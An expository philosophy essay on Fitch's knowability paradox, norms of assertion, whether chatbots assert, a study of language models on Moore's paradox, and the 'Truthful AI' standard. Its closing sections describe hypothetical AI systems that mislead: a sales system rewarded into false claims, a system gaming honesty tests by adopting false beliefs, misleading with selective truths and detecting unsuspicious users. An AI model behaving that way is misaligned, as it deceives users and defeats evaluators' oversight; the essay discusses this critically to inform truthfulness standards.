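A philosopher might give up defining truth and keep a weaker principle, that every truth is one somebody could know. In 1963, the American logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that is a problem even for this principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), he got the proof from an anonymous referee in 1945, and scholars discovered sixty years later that the referee was the logician Alonzo Church.

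Below, K stands for "somebody, at some time, knows that" and ◇ for "it is possible that". The principle is that if P, then ◇KP.

1. Suppose that there is a truth nobody ever knows, and call it P. Then: P, and nobody ever knows P. (P and not-KP)
2. Line 1 is itself a truth, so by the principle somebody could know it. (◇K(P and not-KP))
3. Imagine that somebody does know it. Anyone who knows two things together knows each of them, so she knows P. (KP)
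4. She also knows that nobody ever knows P. People can only know what is true, so nobody ever knows P. (Not-KP)
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so nobody knows the claim in line 1. This follows from logic and from what knowledge is, and not from any accident of history, so nobody could know it. (Not-◇K(P and not-KP))
6. Line 5 contradicts line 2. So if the principle is right, there is no truth that nobody ever knows.
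7. So somebody, at some time, knows every truth.

In the room example, P could be "There were 23 people." Perhaps somebody could have known that. But nobody could have known both that there were 23 people and that nobody would ever know it, because learning the first would have made the second false.

Few philosophers accept line 7, which would mean that somebody at some time knows how many people were in every room there has ever been. But they disagree about what the proof shows. The philosopher Timothy Williamson calls the proof an embarrassment for certain theories rather than a paradox, because common sense never implied that every truth can be known. Others find it suspicious that such a short argument could get from "somebody could know it" to "somebody does".

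### From "known" to "justified"

Fitch's argument is about knowledge, so it doesn't automatically apply to the views of Peirce, Putnam and Wright, who wrote about justified belief. Line 4 relies on the fact that whatever is known is true, but a justified belief can be false.

Suppose that there were 23 people in the room and that nobody ever justifiably believes there were. Someone who justifiably believed this whole claim would justifiably believe both that there were 23 people and that nobody ever justifiably believes it. Her second belief would be false, since she is a counterexample, but nothing so far prevents a justified belief from being false. She might hold it because an expert she had every reason to trust told her that her beliefs about history are never justified. Her state of mind would be odd but not impossible, so the proof goes no further.

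The argument needs the further premise that a justified belief is true if someone forms it in good enough conditions. The second belief would then have to be true, which contradicts the fact that she justifiably believes the first. Neither Dewey's warranted assertibility nor the approval of one of Rorty's actual audiences obviously supplies this premise. But anyone who identifies truth with ideal justification is committed to it, because the purpose of idealising was to ensure that justified beliefs would not be false. As Wright explains, Putnam's formula therefore fails for "P, and nobody ever rationally believes P". People never check most things, so there must be many truths of this kind, but nobody in good conditions would believe one of them.

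An alternative premise is that a clear-headed person who justifiably believes something can tell that she justifiably believes it. She would then have no justification for denying that anyone justifiably believes it. The premise is plausible for ideal inquirers, but much less so for ordinary people.

### Restricting the principle or changing the logic

The philosopher Neil Tennant restricts the principle to claims that people could know without contradicting themselves. This covers "There were 23 people in the room" but not "There were 23 people in the room and nobody ever knows it." Dummett restricts the principle to basic statements and builds up the truth of complex ones from those. Either restriction blocks Fitch's proof at line 2.

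Critics complain that the only reason for these restrictions is to avoid the proof. Williamson also tried to rebuild the paradox from claims that seem to pass Tennant's test. Suppose that a fragment of Roman pottery lies at a certain spot and nobody ever finds out. Then the fragment is there and, if anyone ever knows it is there, the number of books now on Williamson's desk is even. The second part is true because nobody ever knows. If somebody could know this whole claim, then in that possible situation the number would be even, and since a given number can't change from odd to even, it is even in fact. But the same argument with "odd" in place of "even" proves that the number is odd. Tennant answers that knowing one of the two claims always implies an arithmetical falsehood, such as that 13 is even, so that claim fails his test.

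Tennant has a good reply to the charge that his restriction is arbitrary, which is that Fitch's proof depends on a few peculiar claims of the form "p, and nobody knows that p." He thinks the more interesting question is whether any truths are out of reach because of their subject matter. That question is still open, and lost facts are the natural place to look for an answer. "There were 23 people in the room" is about as simple as a claim can be, so Tennant's restriction does not exclude it.

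The philosopher Dorothy Edgington proposed a different restriction, to truths about the actual situation. In another possible course of events, somebody counted the people in the room. Perhaps that person could know that in our history there were 23 people and nobody ever found out. Williamson objected that a merely possible person cannot think about our history specifically, because she has no causal contact with it and uses "actual" to mean her own situation. Edgington has since defended her proposal for cases where the two histories share the relevant part of their past.

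Williamson himself pointed out in 1982 that changing the logic blocks the last line. Intuitionism began as a view about mathematics, on which a claim is true only if it can be proved. In intuitionist logic, refuting the denial of a claim does not establish the claim. Intuitionists therefore accept line 6, that there is no truth nobody ever knows, without accepting line 7, that somebody knows every truth. They can even say that not every truth is known, which in their logic is consistent with line 6.

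Intuitionists who keep the principle must still accept that if nobody ever knows P, then P is false, which is implausible outside mathematics. If nobody ever knows how many people were in a room, it follows that there weren't 23, that there weren't 22, and so on for every number, including zero. To avoid this, they have to deny that any fact is ever lost for good, which was roughly Peirce's reply. Some philosophers, including Dummett, accept the intuitionistic consequences, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy most find a change of logic unsatisfying on its own. Jc Beall would change logic more drastically, by allowing some contradictions about knowledge to be true. There is still no consensus about whether the proof goes wrong, or where.

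### Convergence as a hope

The Canadian philosopher Cheryl Misak avoids the problem by reading Peirce as describing belief rather than defining truth. On her reading, people who believe something commit themselves to the claim that their belief would stand up to further inquiry. She treats the idea that inquiry will converge on an answer as a hope that people need in order to investigate a question at all.

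Peirce's own wording moved in this direction. In the 1878 text, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, scientists are "fully persuaded" that investigation will settle every question to which it applies. In a revised text they are "animated by a cheerful hope", and the "great law" of convergence becomes a "great hope".

Fitch's proof does not refute a hope of this kind. A doctor can hope to cure each patient she treats while knowing that some will die. A historian can likewise hope to answer each question she takes up without believing that every question has an answer she could find. If she stops trying to find out how many people were in the room above the shop, we cannot conclude anything about how many were there.

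But Misak keeps part of the link between truth and justification. She writes that if we could no longer improve on a belief, "there is no point in withholding the title 'true' from it." In the earlier example, the regime forged the records so well that no historian could ever discover that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. The historians can no longer improve on their belief that he did not cross, so they would have no reason of their own to stop calling it true, even though he did cross. Misak's remark is sensible advice to inquirers, and if she means it only as advice, it leaves open what truth is.

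### Dummett's challenge

The replies so far have relied on the thought that there were 23 people whether or not anyone could find out. Dummett questioned whether anybody really has this thought. His argument concerns what it is to understand a sentence:

1. To understand a sentence is to know something about how to use it, and people must be able to learn this and to show in their behaviour that they have learned it.
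2. A speaker can show that she understands "There are 23 people in this room" by counting the people and then agreeing or disagreeing.
3. If nobody could ever recognise whether a sentence is true, no behaviour of this kind would show that a speaker knows what it would be for the sentence to be true.
4. So her understanding can't consist in knowing such a condition. It must consist in knowing what would count as evidence for the sentence or against it.

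Dummett modelled his view on intuitionism, which holds that understanding a mathematical statement means being able to recognise a proof of it. If he is right, people have no conception of a truth that no one could ever recognise, and they are not entitled to assume that every meaningful claim is either true or false. The argument impressed many philosophers. Wright (2012) recalls that reading Dummett's early papers was, in a colleague's words, like having someone switch on the light in a dark cellar, although many problems emerged later.

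Realists, who think a claim can be true even if no one could recognise that it is, deny the third line. Stoutland, in *Realism and Anti-Realism in Davidson's Philosophy of Language*, attributes to Mark Platts the view that a person can know what would make a sentence true without being able to tell whether it is true. The best support for this view is that people understand sentences by understanding their parts. A speaker can show that she understands "people", "room" and "23" by counting the people in a room, and that she understands the past tense by talking about yesterday. These abilities are enough for her to understand "There were 23 people in that room in 1820." She can also show that she understands the sentence by what she infers from it, for instance that 21 people were left if two went home early.

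Wright, who is sympathetic to Dummett, suggests something similar. He doubts that anyone could understand the present tense on its own, just as nobody could understand the even numbers without the odd ones. He also points out that people keep an ability even when circumstances prevent them from using it, as a strong swimmer does in the desert.

A follower of Dummett might answer that all this behaviour fits the more modest hypothesis that the speaker knows what would count as evidence about the room. But that hypothesis doesn't easily explain why she thinks the question has a definite answer even after she learns that all the evidence is gone. She understands that no evidence remains, and she still thinks that some definite number of people were standing in the room. Dummett could call this a habit that people carry over from rooms they can check, but then he has to say what is wrong with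 the habit, since people could once check the room in 1820 too.

The challenge is stronger when no observer, at any time or place, could learn the truth. Putnam's example was "There are no intelligent extraterrestrials." Wright thinks people might have good reason to accept or reject even this if they knew enough about how life begins and how matter is distributed through the universe. He sees it as harmless common sense that they may never learn this because they live in the wrong place. He is more suspicious of the idea that every possible observer could have all the evidence there could ever be and still be wrong. Realists can fairly reply that people understand the sentence because they understand "intelligent", "elsewhere" and "none". But realists can no longer point to a better-placed observer who would have known.

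But realism doesn't depend on some truths being out of reach. Stoutland imagines a community of omniscient people. A realist could still hold that what they say is true because of the things they are talking about. They would know how many people were in the room above the shop, but "There were 23" would be true because 23 people were there.

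## The rule that governs belief and assertion

Because people are not omniscient, they sometimes have good reason to believe something false, or lack good reason to believe something true. The mathematician who told her students in 2025 that Erdős was right had good reasons but was wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether she broke a rule by telling them.

Assertion is the act of stating that something is so. In *Knowing and asserting* (1996), Timothy Williamson proposed that a particular rule defines assertion, much as the rules of chess define chess. People can break that rule and still be asserting. Other standards apply too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Lying to save a life may be the right thing to do overall even if it breaks the rule of assertion, and a person may behave badly by giving away a secret without breaking the rule.

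Three versions of the rule have attracted most of the attention:

- The truth rule: assert P only if P is true. Weiner (2005), in *Must we know what we say?*, defends this version.
- The knowledge rule: assert P only if you know P. This is Williamson's version.
- The reasonable-belief rule: assert P only if it is reasonable for you to believe P. Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, defends it, and Igor Douven had proposed a close relative a year earlier, on which P must be rationally credible to the speaker.

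A person knows something only if it is true and they have good grounds to believe it, so a statement that satisfies the knowledge rule also satisfies the truth rule and the reasonable-belief rule. A statement can satisfy either of those two rules while breaking the other.

### Four test cases

Philosophers mostly test these rules against examples.

Suppose a large, fair lottery has taken place, but nobody has announced the result. Amy, who knows only the odds, tells Ben, "Your ticket did not win," and she is right.

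It seems absurd to say, "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Yet the British philosopher G. E. Moore (1873–1958) noticed that both halves of such a sentence can be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it.

A woman tells a friend, "I have a cat at home." She has had the cat for years and could not have foreseen that thieves would steal it from her house that afternoon.

Stella, a teacher in Lackey's paper, firmly believes in creationism. She also recognises that the evidence favours evolution, so she tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*.

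| Statement | Truth rule | Knowledge rule | Reasonable-belief rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy on the lottery ticket | Proper | Improper | Proper, if long odds make the belief reasonable |
| "It is raining, but I don't believe it" (both halves true) | Proper | Improper | Proper, if the speaker has good evidence for both halves |
| "I have a cat at home" | Improper | Improper | Proper |
| Stella on evolution | Proper | Improper | Proper |

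Many people feel that Amy and Moore's speaker say something they shouldn't, while the cat owner and Stella do nothing wrong. On the face of it, no rule matches all four judgments. The knowledge rule matches the judgments about Amy and Moore's speaker, the reasonable-belief rule matches those about the cat owner and Stella, and the truth rule matches only the one about Stella. Each rule's defenders therefore have to explain the judgments it doesn't match.

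The knowledge rule's best result is its explanation of why nobody can properly say Moore's sentence, "It is raining, but I don't believe it is." The speaker would have to know both halves, and, as in Fitch's argument, nobody can know both together. Knowing that it is raining involves believing it, which would make the second half false.

The knowledge rule also fits some ordinary habits of conversation. A person who can't answer "Is it raining?" says "I don't know", although the question was about rain, not what she knows. Hearers often challenge a statement by asking "How do you know?" But they also ask "Are you sure?", which by the same reasoning would support a rule requiring certainty. And a speaker can usually meet either challenge by giving good reasons, which is all the reasonable-belief rule requires.

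Weiner's truth rule needs help from general principles about cooperative conversation. If Amy tells Ben that his ticket lost, he will think she has seen the result, because he already knows the odds. She has misled him even if she is right. Moore's sentence is odd on this approach because someone trying to say only true things would say "It is raining" only if he believed it, and the speaker then says he doesn't. Weiner also uses predictions to argue against the knowledge rule, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains. A sailor who says that the wind will drop by evening may not know that it will, but he seems to have done nothing improper if it does.

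Douven and Lackey also have to explain why Amy's statement and Moore's sentence sound wrong. They could say that long odds alone don't make it reasonable to believe outright that a ticket lost. Moore's sentence is harder for them to rule out, though perhaps they shouldn't try to rule out every version. Suppose a tourist has read the inspection reports on a glass walkway and watched hundreds of people cross it, but can't stop expecting it to give way. She could intelligibly say, "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it," and she has evidence for both halves.

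The strength of the evidence required seems to depend on what is at stake. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, a host serves a curry from the freezer and dimly remembers cooking it for a vegan dinner. That memory is enough for him to tell a guest who mildly dislikes cheese that the curry contains none, but he needs better evidence to say the same to a guest with a deadly allergy to lactose.

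Willard-Kyle, in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*, proposes a compromise, that people should assert P only if they are *in a position* to know P. Stella passes, since her evidence would give her knowledge if she let it persuade her. Amy fails, because nobody can know from the odds alone that a ticket lost. Moore's speaker fails too, since nobody can know the whole of what he says. The rule gives the expected verdict in these three of the four cases and goes wrong only about the cat, the case in which truth and justification differ most plainly.

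### Breaking a rule without deserving blame

Williamson answers that the cat owner broke the rule but had an excuse. Keith DeRose, who also accepts the knowledge rule, makes the same point by distinguishing primary from secondary propriety. A statement is primarily proper if it satisfies the rule, and secondarily proper if the speaker reasonably thinks it does. A driver with a faulty speedometer who does 40 in a 30 zone has broken the speed limit, even though he reasonably thought he was keeping to it. The cat owner is in the same position under the truth and knowledge rules.

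The distinction also helps with a case that is otherwise a problem for the truth rule. If the woman had lied to her friend by saying she had no cat at home, she would have said something true by accident. Her statement would have been primarily proper under the truth rule, but she wouldn't have deserved credit for it because she would have thought she was breaking the rule.

Critics reply that the rule is now unnecessary. Two women with the same evidence each say that they have a cat at home, but one of the cats has been stolen. We blame neither woman. If one of them had lied, we would blame her whether or not her statement was true. Blame therefore depends on what was reasonable for the speaker to believe, and a rule requiring reasonable belief explains this without a separate theory of excuses. The critics conclude that truth makes no difference to criticism, much as Rorty thought it made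 no difference to inquiry.

The distinction also makes the theories hard to test because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, nothing marks people's intuitions as primary or secondary. Whenever a case seems to refute a rule, its defender can say the intuition is about blame.

A speaker can also be criticized for saying something false, even when she isn't to blame for saying it. When the woman gets home and finds the cat gone, she will tell her friend that she was wrong, taking back the statement even though she had good reasons for making it. By contrast, a man might guess that a train leaves at 9:40 and happen to be right. If someone finds out that he guessed, he may have to admit that he shouldn't have sounded so sure, but he can admit this without saying that the train leaves at some other time. The philosopher John MacFarlane accounts for retractions like the woman's by adding a rule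 to his theory that speakers must retract an assertion if it turns out not to be true.

This shows that truth matters when we assess assertions, but not that making a false assertion breaks a rule. If a surgeon operates faultlessly and the patient dies, the operation has failed, but the surgeon has done nothing impermissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, Neri Marsili takes a similar view of assertion, on which truth is the standard for success, not a condition for permission. The British philosopher Paul Grice earlier suggested a comparable division in his maxims for conversation. He told speakers to *try* to make their contribution true, and prohibited them from saying what they believe to be false or what they lack adequate evidence for.

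This division accounts for the cat example better than the theory of excuses does, because it explains why the woman has something to correct without implying that she did something impermissible. On this view, the mathematician's remark to her students was proper but unsuccessful. The division is also compatible with Price's truth norm, since two people who disagree about a bridge can each think the other is wrong without thinking that he has misbehaved.

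### Whether belief aims at truth

Philosophers have made a parallel claim about belief. Bernard Williams argued in the 1970s that beliefs aim at truth, and he used this to explain why people can't believe things at will. If someone offered you a fortune to believe that it is snowing in your kitchen, you might want to believe it, but wanting the money wouldn't make the snow seem any more likely.

David Velleman used the idea that belief aims at truth to distinguish belief from other states. A child who imagines that the sofa is a boat and a lawyer who assumes for the sake of argument that the witness is honest both treat something as true, and neither has to stop on learning that it is false. A belief, according to Velleman, is supposed to respond to evidence, so a person who learns that it is false should give it up. Nishi Shah observed that when people deliberate about whether to believe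 that it is raining, they immediately turn to asking whether it is raining. Ralph Wedgwood put the claim in terms of correctness, so that a belief is correct if and only if what the person believes is true.

One might turn this into an instruction:

You ought to believe P if and only if P is true.

Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi showed in 2007 that the instruction to believe P if P is true can't be right. Let P be "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining." P is sometimes true, for example during a light shower over an empty stretch of ocean. Under the instruction, you should then believe P, but believing it would make it false, as with the earlier claim that nobody will ever think about a certain chair.

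The obvious repair is to keep only half of the rule, so that one should believe P *only if* P is true. This version doesn't require anyone to believe anything, so it avoids the problem. But someone with no beliefs at all would comply with it perfectly without being a good inquirer.

Wedgwood's formulation works better if we read it as a standard for beliefs that people actually hold. Anyone who believed the awkward sentence would have a false and therefore incorrect belief, but this implies nothing about what people ought to have believed beforehand. On this reading, truth is again a standard of success. It leaves open which questions are worth having beliefs about and how much evidence to collect first.

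### Asking ordinary speakers

Since so much of the argument rests on what sounds proper, several philosophers have run experiments to find out what other people think.

In a 2013 study, John Turri gave participants a story about Maria, who owns so many watches that she relies on a detailed and very accurate inventory. Someone asks whether she has a certain model, and the inventory lists one. The inventory is right in one version, but in another it contains a rare mistake that Maria has no way of suspecting. Participants overwhelmingly answered that she should say she has the watch when the inventory was right, but most answered that she should not when it was wrong. Turri took this as evidence that the rule of assertion requires truth.

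Markus Kneer got the opposite result in four experiments published in 2018. His participants were willing to accept a false statement if the speaker had good reasons for it, and the speaker's knowledge predicted their judgments poorly. In 2021 he extended the work to 1,091 participants in the United States, Germany and Japan. In all three countries, people's judgments suggested that a speaker needs good reasons for a claim but does not need to know it, and that the claim can be false.

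Part of the conflict probably comes from the wording of the question. Marsili and Alex Wiegmann argued in 2021 that asking what someone "should say" is a poor way of asking what she is permitted to say. Participants in the watch study know that the inventory is wrong, but Maria doesn't. When asked whether she should say she has the watch, they may say no and mean only that it would be better if she didn't. Similarly, one might say that a man should not board a plane that is going to crash without implying that he does anything wrong by boarding it.

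The agreement across three countries is good evidence that Kneer's result isn't peculiar to English or to American undergraduates. The result counts against the claim that people generally find blameless false statements improper. But Williamson's followers don't have to make that claim, since they can say that the participants were excusing the speaker. More careful wording of the question reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a participant who calls a statement "acceptable" may still mean that she wouldn't blame anyone for making it.

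The disagreement raises a problem for the comparison with games. Chess players usually know how a bishop moves, and they can check the rule book if they don't. The philosopher Peter Pagin argues that if speakers, like chess players, knew which act they were performing by grasping its rule, they should agree about the rule of assertion. Herman Cappelen goes further and denies that there is a distinct act of assertion with its own rule. One can take a more moderate position, accepting that people hold speakers to standards of truth and evidence without supposing that one short rule defines assertion.

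### Whether language models assert anything

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce sentences that look like assertions. If these sentences aren't assertions, the rule of assertion doesn't, strictly speaking, apply to them.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give reasons to take the appearance seriously. Developers adjust models to give informative answers, and people use them largely because they do so often enough. Chatbots also write fiction, ask questions and quote other people, and readers treat a falsehood in a short story differently from one in a reply to a medical question. When a user challenges an answer, a chatbot will often defend it, explain it or take it back, as human speakers do.

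Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn nevertheless argue that current chatbots can't assert, because nobody can sanction them. As Williams and Bayne report, Butlin and Viebahn's account of sanctions has three parts:

1. Listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is. Some chatbots may meet the second condition too, because developers use people's ratings of answers to change how the models behave. Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots fail the third condition. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, but it isn't asserting anything, and pressing the button doesn't punish it, because it has no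 interests. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests, and they see little reason to think that either is true of today's chatbots.

There could be other reasons why the thermometer doesn't assert. It doesn't understand what "21 degrees" means, and it can't give reasons for a reading or withdraw one. The third condition also looks odd when applied to individual people. A dying man who tells his daughter where he hid the money has nothing to lose if she later finds him unreliable, but he is certainly asserting. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is the kind of being others can sanction, even if it is too late to do so now. But then the condition is about what kind of thing the speaker is, and anyone who thinks chatbots assert will want to know why assertion should depend on that.

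*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) argues against machine assertion on a different ground. Defenders of machine assertion have asked why an airport employee's loudspeaker announcement is an assertion but the same announcement by a computer isn't, when passengers learn the same thing either way. Almotahari replies that in the best cases people pass on knowledge cooperatively, and that cooperating requires what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to take proper account of the listener's purposes and act accordingly. Respect within a joint project has to be mutual, so if a chatbot had this kind of respect for its users, they would owe it respect in return. Almotahari thinks they don't.

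His conclusion depends on reserving "assertion" for a cooperative way of passing on knowledge, which he studies through its best examples, though he allows that the word could be used more widely. A bored clerk who tells a traveller the right platform without caring whether she catches her train seems to be asserting in the ordinary sense. Almotahari can call this a defective case of assertion, but then a chatbot's answer might be one too, unless he has an independent reason to exclude it.

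Others have looked for a middle position. Philip Nickel compared a machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks, but he is responsible for what she says. Williams and Bayne object that in a typical chat no one is obviously in the father's place, since the company, for example, has usually never seen the question. They prefer to call chatbots' statements proto-assertions, a category they draw from how the capacity to assert develops. This seems a sensible description of a borderline case, but it leaves open which rule a proto-assertion should satisfy.

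People can set standards for a machine's output without deciding whether the machine makes assertions, just as they set standards for maps and thermometers. For instance, a rule against negligent falsehoods could apply to a chatbot's answers whichever account of assertion is right.

### Moore's paradox in language models

An easier question is whether language models can recognise what assertion requires of a speaker. In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues used Moore's paradox to test this on twelve models. Eleven had between about 4 and 36 billion parameters, and the size of the other, Claude Haiku 5.5, is undisclosed.

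Researchers took 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each three endings: "but that's okay", which made an ordinary sentence; "but I don't believe that", as in Moore's example; and "but it isn't", which made a contradiction. They told each model that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement and asked whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often, Moore's less often and the contradictions least. Human participants in a similar experiment had ranked them in the same order.

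The models could have been reacting to a familiar string of words, so the researchers changed the wording while keeping the meaning. Acceptance did not generally rise. They then kept the wording but had a teacher ask Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment, so that she isn't vouching for the first half of the sentence. Acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by 53 percentage points on average when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and by 40 when they didn't. For the ordinary sentences, it rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. So most of the models distinguished asserting something from reading it aloud.

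Zheng and colleagues next asked how the models reached these verdicts. They described twelve situations that varied in what was true, what evidence Robin had, what she believed and what she was doing. The models rated how likely Robin was to say various things in each situation. Separately, they rated how likely she was to be in each situation, given what she had said. If a listener interprets Robin by thinking about what she would say, the two sets of ratings should match.

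The models' predictions and explanations often did not match. Most of the models predicted that a Robin with good evidence for a claim she disbelieves would deny it and would not utter Moore's sentence. Yet when told that she *had* uttered it, they treated this situation as a likely explanation. With reasoning on, such mismatches occurred in 27% to 58% of the situations where they were possible, depending on the model family, and were more common than with reasoning off. The researchers found that none of 1,741 written chains of reasoning went from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she was entitled to assert. Without any context, 70% of the chains rejected the sentence by citing a rule, such as Moore's paradox itself. The researchers conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

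The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning need not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. Their scoring may also exaggerate the mismatch. They counted a sentence as ruled out when its rating fell below a threshold, but a remark can be unlikely in every situation and still be evidence for the situation where it is least unlikely. If Robin says something very strange, a listener is right to consider situations in which she would normally have said something else.

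Zheng and colleagues also found that most of the models' predictions fitted the rule "assert only what you believe" better than "assert only what you have justification for". However, the models had rated what Robin was likely to say, not what she was entitled to say. Someone convinced that a walkway is unsafe will probably call it unsafe, even if inspection reports show it is safe. Lackey would agree with that prediction but say that the person shouldn't make the claim.

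## Truthfulness standards for AI systems

An AI system's answers can mislead people whether or not they count as assertions, so setting a standard for them doesn't require settling that question. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) was the first full proposal for such a standard. At the time, the best-known language model was GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT that usually made several false statements in any long conversation. Those mistakes did little harm, because most people knew not to trust it. Evans and colleagues worried more about later systems that would choose statements for their effects. Suppose a company trains a system to sell hats and rewards it for every sale. The system will learn to make whatever claims sell hats, and some of them may be false even though nobody told it to lie.

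Laws and customs against lying mostly depend on what the speaker intended. Evans and colleagues wanted a standard that would apply even if an AI system has no intentions, so they based it on what the system says rather than why. They also decided against a rule based on harm, because someone would then have to trace what each person did after hearing a claim.

### Truthful, honest and undeluded systems

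Evans and colleagues relied only on Tarski's schema for truth and took no side between theories of what truth is. They defined three properties that a system can have, where S is any statement:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, since it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee this. Painter was honest when he reported 48 chromosomes. (A system with no beliefs that never says anything has all three properties, so developers also have to aim for one that is useful.)

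Evans and colleagues gave several reasons for preferring truthfulness to honesty as a standard, even though honesty might seem fairer to ask for. It is unclear what a language model believes, or whether it believes anything, and a developer who wanted a dishonest system could make its workings hard to interpret. A large system may also have many parts, like a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false, in which case the company has arguably lied even though she hasn't.

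Their most interesting reason is that an honesty standard leaves a loophole. Suppose the hat company rewards its system for being honest and also for saying that its hats block all ultraviolet light, which they don't. The system can earn both rewards by coming to believe this claim. It would then pass any test of honesty and still mislead every customer. A truthfulness standard closes the loophole because it tests whether the claim is true, regardless of what the system believes.

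### From falsehoods to negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues start with the obvious rule that AI systems must avoid stating falsehoods, and change it in two ways before proposing it. Both changes move the rule away from truth and towards justification.

The paper makes the first change because the people who check a system's statements don't always know which ones are false, so they can only prohibit statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The paper calls these suspected falsehoods. What probability is unacceptable depends on the context and on how confident the system sounded. A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true could still fail if the system presented it as certain.

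With this change, a true statement can break the rule. If a panel of biologists had checked an AI system's answers in 1930, it would have marked "Humans have 46 chromosomes" as a suspected falsehood and passed "Humans have 48 chromosomes".

The second change allows for what the system could have known. A checker with the police report would call the cat owner's statement false, but an AI system in her position could not have known about the theft. Evans and colleagues thought it unfair to penalise a system for a statement that all its information supported, or for a mistake that no AI system at the time could have recognised. So their rule prohibits a suspected falsehood only if it is negligent, meaning an AI system could feasibly have recognised that it was unacceptably likely to be false.

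The full name for what the rule prohibits is therefore a "negligent suspected-falsehood". The paper usually shortens this to "negligent falsehood" because the purpose is still to reduce actual falsehoods. The shorter name hides the first change, since a negligent falsehood in this sense may be true.

The paper assesses justification by comparing a statement with what other AI systems could have managed in the same situation, much as a court asks what a reasonable driver would have done. It does not rely on the system's own reasons, because if checkers asked only whether a system had done its best, a company could excuse falsehoods by using a weak system.

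One version of the test gives each statement two accuracy scores between 0 and 1, one from human evaluators using whatever tools and evidence they can get, and one from a benchmark group of AI systems. A statement is a negligent falsehood if both scores fall below a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and the hat seller claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only one band of it, UVB. The evaluators test a hat and score the claim at 0.1. If the benchmark systems have seen the maker's test results and score it at 0.2, the claim is negligent. If the only data sheet available was wrong and they score it at 0.8, the claim is false but not negligent. Under the paper's proposal, the company would still be responsible, as if its system had known, if it had the right figures and should have given them to the system.

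When a statement is ambiguous, the evaluators would score each reading and average the scores, giving more weight to readings that listeners are more likely to have in mind. For example, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest, but false if it means largest by volume.

For questions on which informed people reasonably disagree, such as how minimum wages affect employment, Evans and colleagues suggested that evaluators should penalise overconfidence and take no side. A system could not state flatly that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but it could say that this seems to be true in most places and that many people interpret the evidence differently. A claim that includes a probability can still be very confident, such as "God is exactly 72% likely to exist" when offered as the final word after considering all the evidence.

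They thought the rule should start with severe cases, where anyone well informed would call a claim obviously far from the truth, and become stricter as AI systems improved. A system can nearly always avoid these cases by admitting that it isn't sure. The ideal of truth has therefore become a fairly modest rule that a system must not make a claim with more confidence than the evidence allows if a competent AI system could have seen that the claim was probably wrong.

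### Credibility, leeches and capture

Critics soon objected that such a standard measures credibility rather than truth. Evaluators certify that a system rarely says anything they can recognise as badly wrong. If people call the result "truthful AI", users will trust it more than they should. Developers will also train their systems to pass the evaluation, and this training will reward falsehoods that evaluators accept as much as it rewards truths.

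The objection about the name seems right. The paper concedes that nobody has full knowledge of what is true and that every mechanism anyone can specify would make errors. But credibility is still worth having if the evaluators base their verdicts on testing hats, because their approval is then evidence about the hats, as other laboratories' verdicts were evidence about cold fusion. The strength of that evidence depends on how often evaluators accept wrong answers, which people can measure, and on whether training makes evaluators accept them more often.

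A system can also mislead people without stating any falsehood. It can select facts misleadingly, tell a suggestive story, or claim to have "no idea" about a settled question, so that a user who knows how capable it is concludes that the answer is unclear. If a standard removes only explicit falsehoods, a system with a reason to mislead may rely more on these methods, just when users have become more trusting.

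Evans and colleagues distinguished between narrow truthfulness, which means avoiding falsehoods, and broad truthfulness, which also includes not misleading people with true statements and being open about the limits of one's knowledge. They wanted both, but thought only the narrow kind was definite enough to enforce. They suggested getting from narrow to broad truthfulness by asking follow-up questions, a method they called truthfulness amplification. For example, if a firm of auditors had a long public record of judging whether AI systems had misled people, a user could ask a system, "Would the auditors judge that you were misleading me in the last three minutes?" This question has a fairly clear answer, so a wrong answer would be a negligent falsehood.

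Amplification should work well for people who suspect something. It helps less when someone suspects nothing and never asks, and a system with detailed information about its user may be able to detect whether that user is suspicious.

Another objection is that evaluators in an earlier century would have endorsed treating patients with leeches. In 1833 France imported around 40 million leeches, largely because leading doctors believed that bleeding relieved inflammation. Evaluators who consulted those doctors would have approved an AI system that recommended leeches for pneumonia and penalised one that flatly called them useless. In 1835 the Paris physician Pierre Louis published counts of his patients suggesting that bleeding did much less for pneumonia than his colleagues supposed.

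The paper proposes that a system should be free to make nearly any claim, however unpopular, if it adds suitable caveats. Its example is a system that says the Earth seems flat to it but that almost every scientist disagrees. A system in 1833 could have said that leeches seemed to do little good, although most doctors would call this false. After 1835 it could have reported Louis's figures without a caveat, since those were a matter of record. Evaluators should treat many of their verdicts as provisional and go back to the evidence instead of relying on precedent.

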